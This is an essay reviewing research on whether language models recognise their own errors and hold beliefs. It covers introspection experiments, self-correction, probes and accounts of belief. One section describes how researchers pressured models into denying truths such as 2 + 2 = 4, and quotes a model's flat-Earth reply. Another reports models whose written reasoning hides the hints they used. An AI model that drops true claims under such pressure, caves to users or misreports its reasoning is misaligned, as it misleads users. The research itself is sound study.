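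The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence under heavy penalties was 67 per cent, so it should have declined most of them. It still answered, as did the other models, and instructing them to use their confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the formula to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information about its likely errors that it had not used when answering.

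A model can decline more often when it is less confident and still answer too often when errors carry a heavy penalty, which could explain why confidence drives declining in one set of experiments but fails to guide it in another. GPT-4o declined the questions it was less confident about, and it also declined more when the experimenters told it directly what level of confidence to require. Wang and colleagues left the models to work out that level from the penalty. The models differed too, so part of the disagreement may come from how developers trained them.

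### Planted thoughts and disowned words

When a model says that it has made a mistake, the statement may depend on something going on inside it, or the model may only have learned that people say such things. Lindsey (2026) approached this question in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by recording the internal activity that goes with a word such as "bread" and adding it to the activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model was then asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, it detected and named the thought in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

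Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before writing the word for it, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text. In one trial that failed this test, Opus 4.1 first denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its state of mind, remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought. Even in successful trials, the model may have made up its descriptions of what the thought felt like.

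Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on error. The experimenters inserted "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident. But if they also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes gave a reason. The word was equally out of place in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on how well the word matched what its earlier activity had prepared it to say.

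This is probably the clearest evidence that a language model can register something like an error, since its response depends on whether what appeared matches what it was set to write. But disowning a word is not the same as judging that one made a mistake. A woman who finds a stranger's coat on her peg may say "That's not mine" without thinking she has done anything wrong.

Later experiments suggest that such reports are more than learned phrasing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the planted-thought test on open models. Before the later stages of its training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a planted thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one, as one would expect of a model that had picked up the language of introspection from books and websites. Afterwards, it detected some planted thoughts and made no false claims. Another model, OLMo, gained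 the ability when developers trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, but not when they trained it on good answers alone.

The same researchers found parts of the network that respond to a planted disturbance by switching off other parts that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also raised false claims from zero to 7.3 per cent. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed only where in the text the disturbance occurred, keeping the visible text the same, and found that the model's reports followed the disturbance. So at least some reports depend on the internal states they describe.

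A model may detect very little about its own mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models can notice that something unusual has happened but cannot reliably identify it. Similarly, a person who misjudges a stair feels a jolt before knowing what went wrong.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. If a model could inspect its own knowledge of language, its judgements should match the probabilities it assigns to sentences better than those another model assigns, but they did not. A self-report can also be accurate without introspection. A man who knows he has an exam in an hour may correctly say that he is nervous without paying attention to how he feels. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass* in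 *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, and found that ordinary training on correct self-reports leads to it. They had more success when they altered an internal value during training and taught the model to report the altered value. A developer who only rewarded a model for admitting its errors might therefore teach it which kinds of question are usually hard, rather than how to tell that it has just made a mistake.

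### "Wait, that is wrong"

Early tests of whether models could check their own answers gave mixed results. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models could judge with some reliability whether their answers were true. But Agolli cites a 2024 study by Jie Huang and colleagues in which models that reviewed their reasoning without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them.

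Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate even if it has some ability to spot its errors. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, then on review spoils one in ten of its right answers and corrects three in ten of its wrong ones. It is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it spoils 8 and corrects only 6, which leaves 78 right. A model that backs down whenever a user objects has not detected an error either, even when the objection is right, because the user found the mistake.

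These studies are a poor guide to current reasoning models. Developers train these models with rewards for reaching the right answer, so training will make them recheck their steps more often if doing so tends to lead to right answers. Their written reasoning often contains remarks such as "wait, that is wrong", followed by a second attempt.

Repairs of this kind could matter a great deal in long pieces of work. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps and any uncorrected slip ruins it. A model that slipped on one step in a hundred and repaired nothing would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. If it repaired nine slips in ten, it would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. But a model that slipped on one step in a thousand and repaired nothing would do equally well, so we cannot tell from a score based on final answers whether a model is catching its own mistakes.

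A model's own mistakes are in one way harder for it to find than other people's. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably confirm that answer when it checks, because the false association that produced it is still there. Another person's solution is less likely to contain the same mistakes. Success with other people's errors therefore shows that a model can tell good reasoning from bad, but not that it can do so where its own knowledge is wrong.

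When a reasoning model rereads its own working, it may also treat it like any other text, but it could still recognise an error. Someone who finds a wrong sum in an old notebook can recognise her own mistake by reading, without introspection. Until she notices that the handwriting is hers, though, she knows only that someone made a mistake. Lindsey is right to exclude reports that a model could base on its own output, since the aim was to test introspection. Recognising one's own error requires treating the earlier statement as one's own, but it does not require introspection of that kind.

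A model can write "wait, that is wrong" without having detected a mistake, because it can learn from human writing when such phrases usually occur. The phrase might even improve the model's answers even if it doesn't report a detected error, because the text that follows it usually contains a fresh attempt. There is also evidence that models' written reasoning can misdescribe how they reached an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which every example in the prompt had its correct answer listed first. Models began to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In another study, researchers planted hints in the prompt, and models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

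An experiment could test whether a model detects an error or only reacts to a phrase such as "wait, that is wrong". Researchers could insert that phrase after a step in the model's own correct working. If the model then invented a fault, the phrase would be causing the correction. They could also insert an error without comment and see whether the model stopped there. A model that ignored the false comment, stopped at the real error, said which step was wrong, and revised only the results that depended on it would be doing much of what the witness did when she reconsidered the colour of the car. This would be better evidence that the model recognised an error than any confidence rating, since a model can give a low rating without identifying anything as mistaken.

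### Why a system might keep what it judges unjustified

Agolli argues that a system built to correct itself can become worse if it gives up every conclusion it judges to be unjustified. In one of Agolli's examples, an AI agent examines the code of a software library and correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit a function in the library. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, without pointing to any particular flaw. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent can't know that. It accepts the warning when it assesses its own reasoning, but still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

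The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio offers the best defence of giving way to warnings of error. Giving way only to accurate warnings would be better still, but people would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect, which they normally cannot be. If most warnings are accurate, their best policy is to accept them all. Agolli replies that an artificial system might have this sensitivity, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep might use information that its self-assessment cannot use.

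Suppose an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each. Nine in ten warnings are accurate, so 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded, meaning that the agent reached them by sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and gets nothing for dropping either. Dropping everything scores 0 and keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, so if these are the only two policies available, the agent should drop everything.

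Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that occurs with 95 per cent of its well-founded conclusions and 5 per cent of its ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the marked conclusions, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores +50. About 68 per cent of the conclusions it keeps are well-founded, compared with 10 per cent of the original thousand.

This works only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to occur with a well-founded conclusion as with an ill-founded one, because there are nine ill-founded conclusions for every well-founded one. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If the signal occurred with 12 per cent of the ill-founded conclusions instead of 5, the agent would keep 108 of them and score −13, which is worse than dropping everything.

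Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. The self-assessment is then right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it still rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, including 57 that are well-founded. Dropping every conclusion it rejects would lower the score from 50 to 37.

A judge that is right 92 per cent of the time can still be wrong in most of these cases, because the rule matters only where the self-assessment and the signal disagree, and those cases are unusual. Similarly, a spell-checker may be right about nearly every word in a novel but wrong about most of the words it underlines, if the author spells well and the characters have strange names.

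A negative self-assessment is still a good reason to check a conclusion. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that its self-assessment rejects are ill-founded, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. Suppose that a report gains a point for each well-founded conclusion and loses one for each ill-founded conclusion, and that for 0.2 points the agent can have a conclusion checked and withhold it if the check finds a flaw. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them all first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should lead to further scrutiny, but should force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that dropping such conclusions improves the set it keeps.

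Developers also cannot solve the problem by rewarding a system when its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, because the easiest way to earn the reward may be to approve of whatever it concludes. Agolli contrasts the software agent with an auditing agent that decides an invoice was paid twice because two entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The auditing agent correctly judges its conclusion to be unjustified but keeps it anyway. Both agents believe something that they judge to be unjustified, but only the auditing agent should change its conclusion, so the conflict alone is not enough to tell whether an agent should do so.

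The arithmetic is correct, but the signal is hypothetical. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether a model's reasoning was sound rather than whether its answer was correct. One student may reach the right number through two slips that cancel out, while another reasons perfectly from a misprinted figure and gets the wrong one. A signal that tracked only correctness would rate the first student higher. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes against correct answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the confidence they measured. On the scale used for the probes, Agolli's signal would score 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia, and it would have to reach that score among conclusions that had already attracted a credible warning.

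Agolli proposes tests that include true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false ones reached by good reasoning from misleading information. If researchers found a signal that varied with the quality of the reasoning, they could strengthen or weaken it while leaving the warning unchanged. On Agolli's hypothesis, this should change which conclusions the model keeps but not what it says about whether they are justified. Where the signal is strong, changing the evaluator's record should affect only what the model says. Such a model would respond to the quality of its own reasoning without being able to recognise it. If its self-assessment changed along with the signal, the model would have access to that information and could use it when deciding what to believe.

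## Whether systems that learn from error have beliefs

When a coding agent reads the report of a failed test, rewrites a function and runs the test again, most people would say it thought the bug was in that function. Davidson used the example of a heat-seeking missile to warn that such a description can be useful and still be false. Philosophers have looked at both the internal workings of language models and the consistency of their behaviour to find out whether such descriptions are false of them, but they disagree about which matters more.

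### Inner states that represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the conditions that the main theories set for representation. They discuss five conditions from different theories: the model's inner states must carry information about the world, affect its output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process like natural selection.

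One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Probes could predict from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board. A probe might have computed this itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers altered the activity as if a piece had changed colour. The model then favoured moves that were legal on the altered board. So its activity carried information about the board, and the model used that information to predict moves.

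Some evidence about structure comes from an experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. Researchers gave it the names of a few shades of red, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. It could then match names to numbers for shades of blue, which suggests that it already had some map of how colours relate to each other.

Sceptics call such models "stochastic parrots" because developers train them to predict the next word, not to represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can help a model predict words. A model with some grasp of physics should do better at predicting a physics textbook. They also doubt that a model needs eyes to represent cats, since cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the model. (Many models now take in images too.) These replies are good, but training on text also rewards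 a model for reproducing common mistakes, such as calling the whale a fish.

Representing something is also not the same as believing it. A detective can suppose that the butler is guilty without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether language models have robust dispositions to act, and conclude that this question is open.

Some of the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the person who receives the offer. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they break a task into parts, write a plan, and change it when a test fails. There are also objections: users set the agents' goals, each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training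 may leave a mix of unrelated tendencies that depend on the prompt. The objection about goals seems weak, because a plumber's goals for the day also come from her customers. The last objection is more worrying, because if a small change in wording leads a model to behave quite differently, it is hard to say what it believes or wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to this worry. One is that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model may have one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is lying to some of them. The second reply could explain almost any pattern of behaviour. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that one can make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. Wilder concludes that it is useful to talk about a model's beliefs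 only when they are measured against what a rational agent ought to believe in its position.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a test for individual inner states in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Suppose a probe reads from a model's activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein require four things before anyone calls the state it has found belief-like:

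- *Accuracy*: the state should usually be right about matters on which one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the states should fit together. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state should mark truth in different subjects, such as geography and biology.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in producing its output.

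These requirements are harder to meet than they may look. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports that earlier probes failed to generalise. For example, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" could fail on sentences containing "not". It had detected something that correlated with truth in its training sentences rather than truth itself.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria and got better results than earlier studies. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, the researchers pushed a model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with truth or falsity, and this reliably changed what the model did. Coherence was only moderate. The models met the uniformity requirement when the probe was trained on varied subjects. Results were especially good for single attention heads, the parts of a network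 that carry information from one word to another. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, on which a belief is whatever plays a belief's role.

Moderate coherence need not disqualify the models from having beliefs, since people's beliefs are only moderately coherent too. David Lewis, for example, held three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true. Uniformity is more doubtful, because a probe trained on many subjects might combine several narrow signals, one for each subject. Testing the probe on a subject left out of its training would be stricter.

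None of the four criteria requires recognising an error. A state could be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful in a model that never represented any of its own states.

### Why probes may not be enough

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes could establish belief even if all the results were good. One problem is that researchers choose the labels. A probe trained on sentences marked "true" and "false" may detect what experts widely believe, or what most people would find reasonable, rather than truth, because the three nearly always coincide in the training sentences.

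Another problem is *acceptance*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose the treasurer of a village hall believes that a new roof will cost about £8,000. She budgets £11,000 and works out everything else from that figure, because running out of money would be a disaster. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with the rest of the budget. Unlike belief, though, it depends on the stakes. If a friend offered her a small bet on the cost, she would use her £8,000 estimate.

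Friedman and Duede argue that a probe cannot show which of these states it has found, but that behaviour in varied situations could. An experimenter might ask a model whether a mushroom is edible, once for a pub quiz and once for somebody's dinner. If the model's estimate of the chance that the mushroom is poisonous stays the same while its advice changes, the estimate is more like a belief. The experiment seems worth doing because Kumaran found that models' stated confidence reflects how ready they are to commit to an answer more than how likely they are to be right.

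They borrow an example from neuroscience to show why behaviour should come first. Some fish find things in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals spread over the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small area. They then tested these smaller signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

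The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Friedman and Duede sometimes draw. By watching the fish, the researchers learned where to look, but they had to look inside to find the filter. The same behaviour can also have several explanations. A model that starts to agree with a user may have changed its belief, or it may only be expressing agreement.

### Belief without experience

Schwitzgebel would judge whether a model has a belief mainly by its behaviour and the inferences it draws. His notion of belief* lets him set aside whether the model feels anything. If a model says that the last train leaves at 23:10, plans an evening around that time, and warns a user who wants to stay for another drink, it has much of the pattern that makes up the belief.

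This approach requires a pattern that holds across many situations, so it does not attribute belief as easily as critics usually complain. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, look for such patterns by giving models pairs of options that differ in several graded attributes. For example, one flat might be cheaper and the other closer to work. They find that the models' choices fit a systematic structure and are not just a series of separate answers with reasons attached. This gives a dispositionalist some grounds for attributing belief, but it is only a small part of the pattern found in a person who thinks that rent matters more than distance. She would also complain about expensive flats, advise friends against them, and be pleased if her rent did not go up.

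A dispositionalist should therefore expect models to be in-between cases for many beliefs. How far a model falls short of full belief depends largely on whether its pattern of dispositions persists under pressure.

### Stability

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb holds that a belief must keep a high probability under a range of suppositions. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, explains the condition and applies it to language models. Let r be a threshold of at least 1/2 and less than 1. An agent believes A if and only if

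P(A | E) > r

for every E that has some probability and that the agent does not believe to be false.

A lottery shows why a high probability alone is not enough for belief. If there are 100 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 7 will lose is 0.99, but it falls to 0.5 on the supposition that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8. Someone with no special information has not ruled this supposition out, so on Leitgeb's condition she thinks it very likely that ticket 7 will lose but does not believe it.

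The last part of the condition matters too, as a case with Wu's numbers shows. A woman thinks the probability is 0.98 that her keys are in her coat, 0.01 that they are in her bag, and 0.01 that she has lost them. She believes that they are in her coat, and so that she has not lost them. Supposing that they were not in her coat would lower the probability that she has not lost them from 0.99 to 0.5, but this does not count against her belief, because she believes that supposition is false. Under every supposition she leaves open, the probability that she has not lost them is at least 98/99.

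Suppose that a model says the capital of Australia is Canberra, a user asks whether it is sure, and it switches to Sydney. If the model believed its first answer, the probability of Canberra should have stayed above 1/2 under any supposition it left open, so taking the user's question into account could not by itself have led it to believe the contrary. Wu stresses how much this argument assumes. The first answer must express a belief that meets Leitgeb's condition, the challenge must be evidence compatible with everything else the model believes, the model must revise by the rules of probability, and its later answer must report what it then believes.

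So if a model changes its answer, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the change alone. The model may have worked out the answer afresh or taken on a different role in the conversation. Or the challenge may have been good evidence that the answer was wrong. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and users challenge 10 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. After a challenge, the probability that the answer is right is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4, and the model would be sensible to drop it.

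With a threshold of 1/2, we can describe this model in two ways. If it had left open that the user might object, it never believed its answer in Leitgeb's sense and only thought it probable. If it had believed that nobody would object, it could have believed its answer too, because it had ruled out the supposition that would undermine it. The condition then allows it to change its mind when somebody does object. Either way, giving up an answer under challenge does not prove that a system has no beliefs, since people often do the same, for example about where a friend is living.

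### Talking models out of arithmetic

It would be more telling if a model gave up a claim that much else depends on. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make models give up five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. They used only personal pressure and general arguments for doubt, with no evidence against any of the claims.

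Personal pressure was enough to make all eight older models give up the claims, usually after three to eight turns. For example, the researchers might get a model to agree that it and the user were partners, say that partners need shared beliefs, and then ask it to deny evolution. Some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted this. The researchers then argued that a model cannot check the data it learned from. Once a model had admitted this, they told it that it therefore had no right to reject any particular claim. If that also failed, they stopped discussing the claim and criticised the model's way of arguing. They eventually got every model to give up the claims.

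Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims are not core beliefs for the models, at least under this kind of pressure. They do not conclude that models lack beliefs, or that models have no core beliefs. The test was also easy to fail, because a model failed if it gave way in one of five conversations, either by agreeing that the claim was false or by suspending judgement. The study does not report how often the models gave way.

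A philosophy student may be unable to answer the argument that she could be dreaming, and may even say in a seminar that she doesn't know whether she has hands, but she will still use them to pick up her bag. Sokol and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people would more often admit that they could not answer such an argument and keep the belief anyway. That seems likely for 2 + 2 = 4.

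The larger difficulty is telling a changed belief from a performance. When DeepSeek Reasoner was asked to be vulnerable and take a risk, "just between us", it replied that it was putting down its shield and that the Earth was flat. The reply reads like a performance. GPT-4o went further and described ships fading into the haze and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. Someone who believed the Earth was flat would draw such conclusions, but so would a novelist writing about a flat Earth. The researchers told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers that the models marked as pretence, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so.

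A user could find out more by asking a model that has agreed the Earth is flat for the shortest route from Santiago to Sydney. If it describes a path that curves far to the south, as the shortest route on a globe does, it is probably still relying on a round Earth. The researchers suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives in. Here behavioural evidence needs to be combined with evidence from probes, which Friedman and Duede argue is also insufficient on its own.

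### Whose belief would it be?

If something in one of these conversations did come to believe that the Earth was flat, the believer might be the network, the character the network was playing, or something that existed only in that conversation.

The network is the obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs, because it is what developers train. But one network may be running thousands of conversations at once, and it may say that the Earth is flat in one and round in another. Perhaps it is like Lewis, who kept his beliefs about Princeton in separate compartments. But Lewis could eventually bring his beliefs together and notice the conflict, whereas two conversations stay separate unless somebody copies text from one into the other.

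The helpful assistant that developers train most models to play may seem a better candidate for having beliefs, because its manner and opinions are fairly constant from one conversation to the next. But an actor playing Macbeth says that he sees a dagger without believing that there is one, and Macbeth, who does believe it, is fictional. If the assistant is fictional in the same way, there may be nothing real that has its beliefs. The comparison assumes an actor whose own beliefs differ from the character's. Probes could provide some evidence about this by showing whether the network still treats "the Earth is round" as true while the assistant denies it.

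The remaining possibility is that each session is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. This helps them answer Grace Helton's requirement that believers be able to update their beliefs. The information stored in a released network would not meet this requirement because the network's weights are fixed, but the activity that a prompt produces changes as the conversation goes on. They therefore allow that a model could have beliefs that are active in a conversation, even if the information stored in its weights does not count as belief.

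There is some evidence for states of this kind. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial sources. Each source had hidden states that affected which symbols it produced, much as the man drawing marbles might suspect that somebody had swapped the bags. The best way to predict such a source is to keep a running probability for each hidden state. Simple probes could read these probabilities from the models' activity. Where the probabilities contained more information than predicting the very next symbol requires, the activity contained more too. The weights were the same throughout, so these states belonged to the particular sequence that the model was reading. (The "belief" in the title is a technical term for the probabilities.)

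What counts as recognising one's own error depends on whether the believer is the network, the conversation or the character. Suppose that on Monday a model tells a user to change trains at the wrong station. On Tuesday she pastes Monday's conversation into a new one, and the model replies, "I was wrong about that." This is recognition of its own mistake if the believer is the network, but not if the believer is the conversation, because the mistake was made in a different one. If the company replaced the network overnight, only the character is the same. All three usually stay the same within a single conversation, so experiments on whether a model can catch its own mistakes there can go ahead without settling which of them is the believer.

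### Verdicts

The table applies four accounts of belief to four kinds of system. The image classifier is a fully trained system like AlexNet, and the game player is a system like DQN that is still learning. A language model that "keeps learning" is one whose weights continue to change as people use it.

| System | Dretske | Forward-looking content | Davidson | Dispositional account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
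| Image classifier | Yes, by his 1988 conditions, because learning connected its panda state to the label "panda" partly because the state indicated pandas. | No, because the errors that shaped it came from people's labels, and it no longer revises anything. | No, because it has no idea that a picture could look like a panda and not show one. | No, because labelling pictures is almost all it can do with what it detects. |
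| Game-playing reinforcement learner | Yes, because rewards kept its states connected to moves that suited what the states indicated. | Partly, because it revises its estimates when they conflict with later ones, but engineers supply the score. | No, because it registers errors without thinking of any estimate as mistaken. | Barely, because it acts sensibly in its game but has few of a believer's other dispositions. |
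| Language model with fixed weights | Probably, because training shaped its states by what they indicated, though this may have been facts about text. | Unclear, because it can revise only within a conversation, and this may not count as learning. | Not shown, because it can say that it was wrong without grasping what being wrong is. | In between, because it infers and explains much as a believer would but can be inconsistent under pressure. |
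| Language model that keeps learning | Yes, if what it now does depends on how its earlier actions turned out. | Yes, if it detects its own mismatches, but not if a separate program corrects it overnight. | Not shown, because a change of weights need not involve any thought about a mistake. | Closer to yes, if what it learns in one conversation shows up in others. |

The verdicts in the first column are based on Dretske's 1988 conditions and don't take into account his later doubts about artificial intelligence. Butlin's objection that these conditions are too weak applies most clearly to the classifier.

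Suppose developers improved a language model with fixed weights until it could reliably find a mistaken step in its own work, explain what was wrong, and revise only what depended on that step. Dretske's verdict would stay the same, because the training that gave the model's states their content had already ended. The forward-looking verdict would change only if the model also became less likely to repeat the mistake. On the dispositional account, the new ability would count towards the model having beliefs, as one more part of a pattern that already included a good deal of inference and explanation.

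Only Davidson's verdict could depend on whether a model can recognise its own errors. A model that treated its own earlier judgement as false would meet one of his requirements for belief. He might still deny that a model that had learned only from text has beliefs, because he also required a history of contact with the things it talks about.

On the other three accounts, letting the model keep learning could strengthen the case that it has beliefs. It would not do so on Davidson's account if the model was still like the pupil who never sees her marks.
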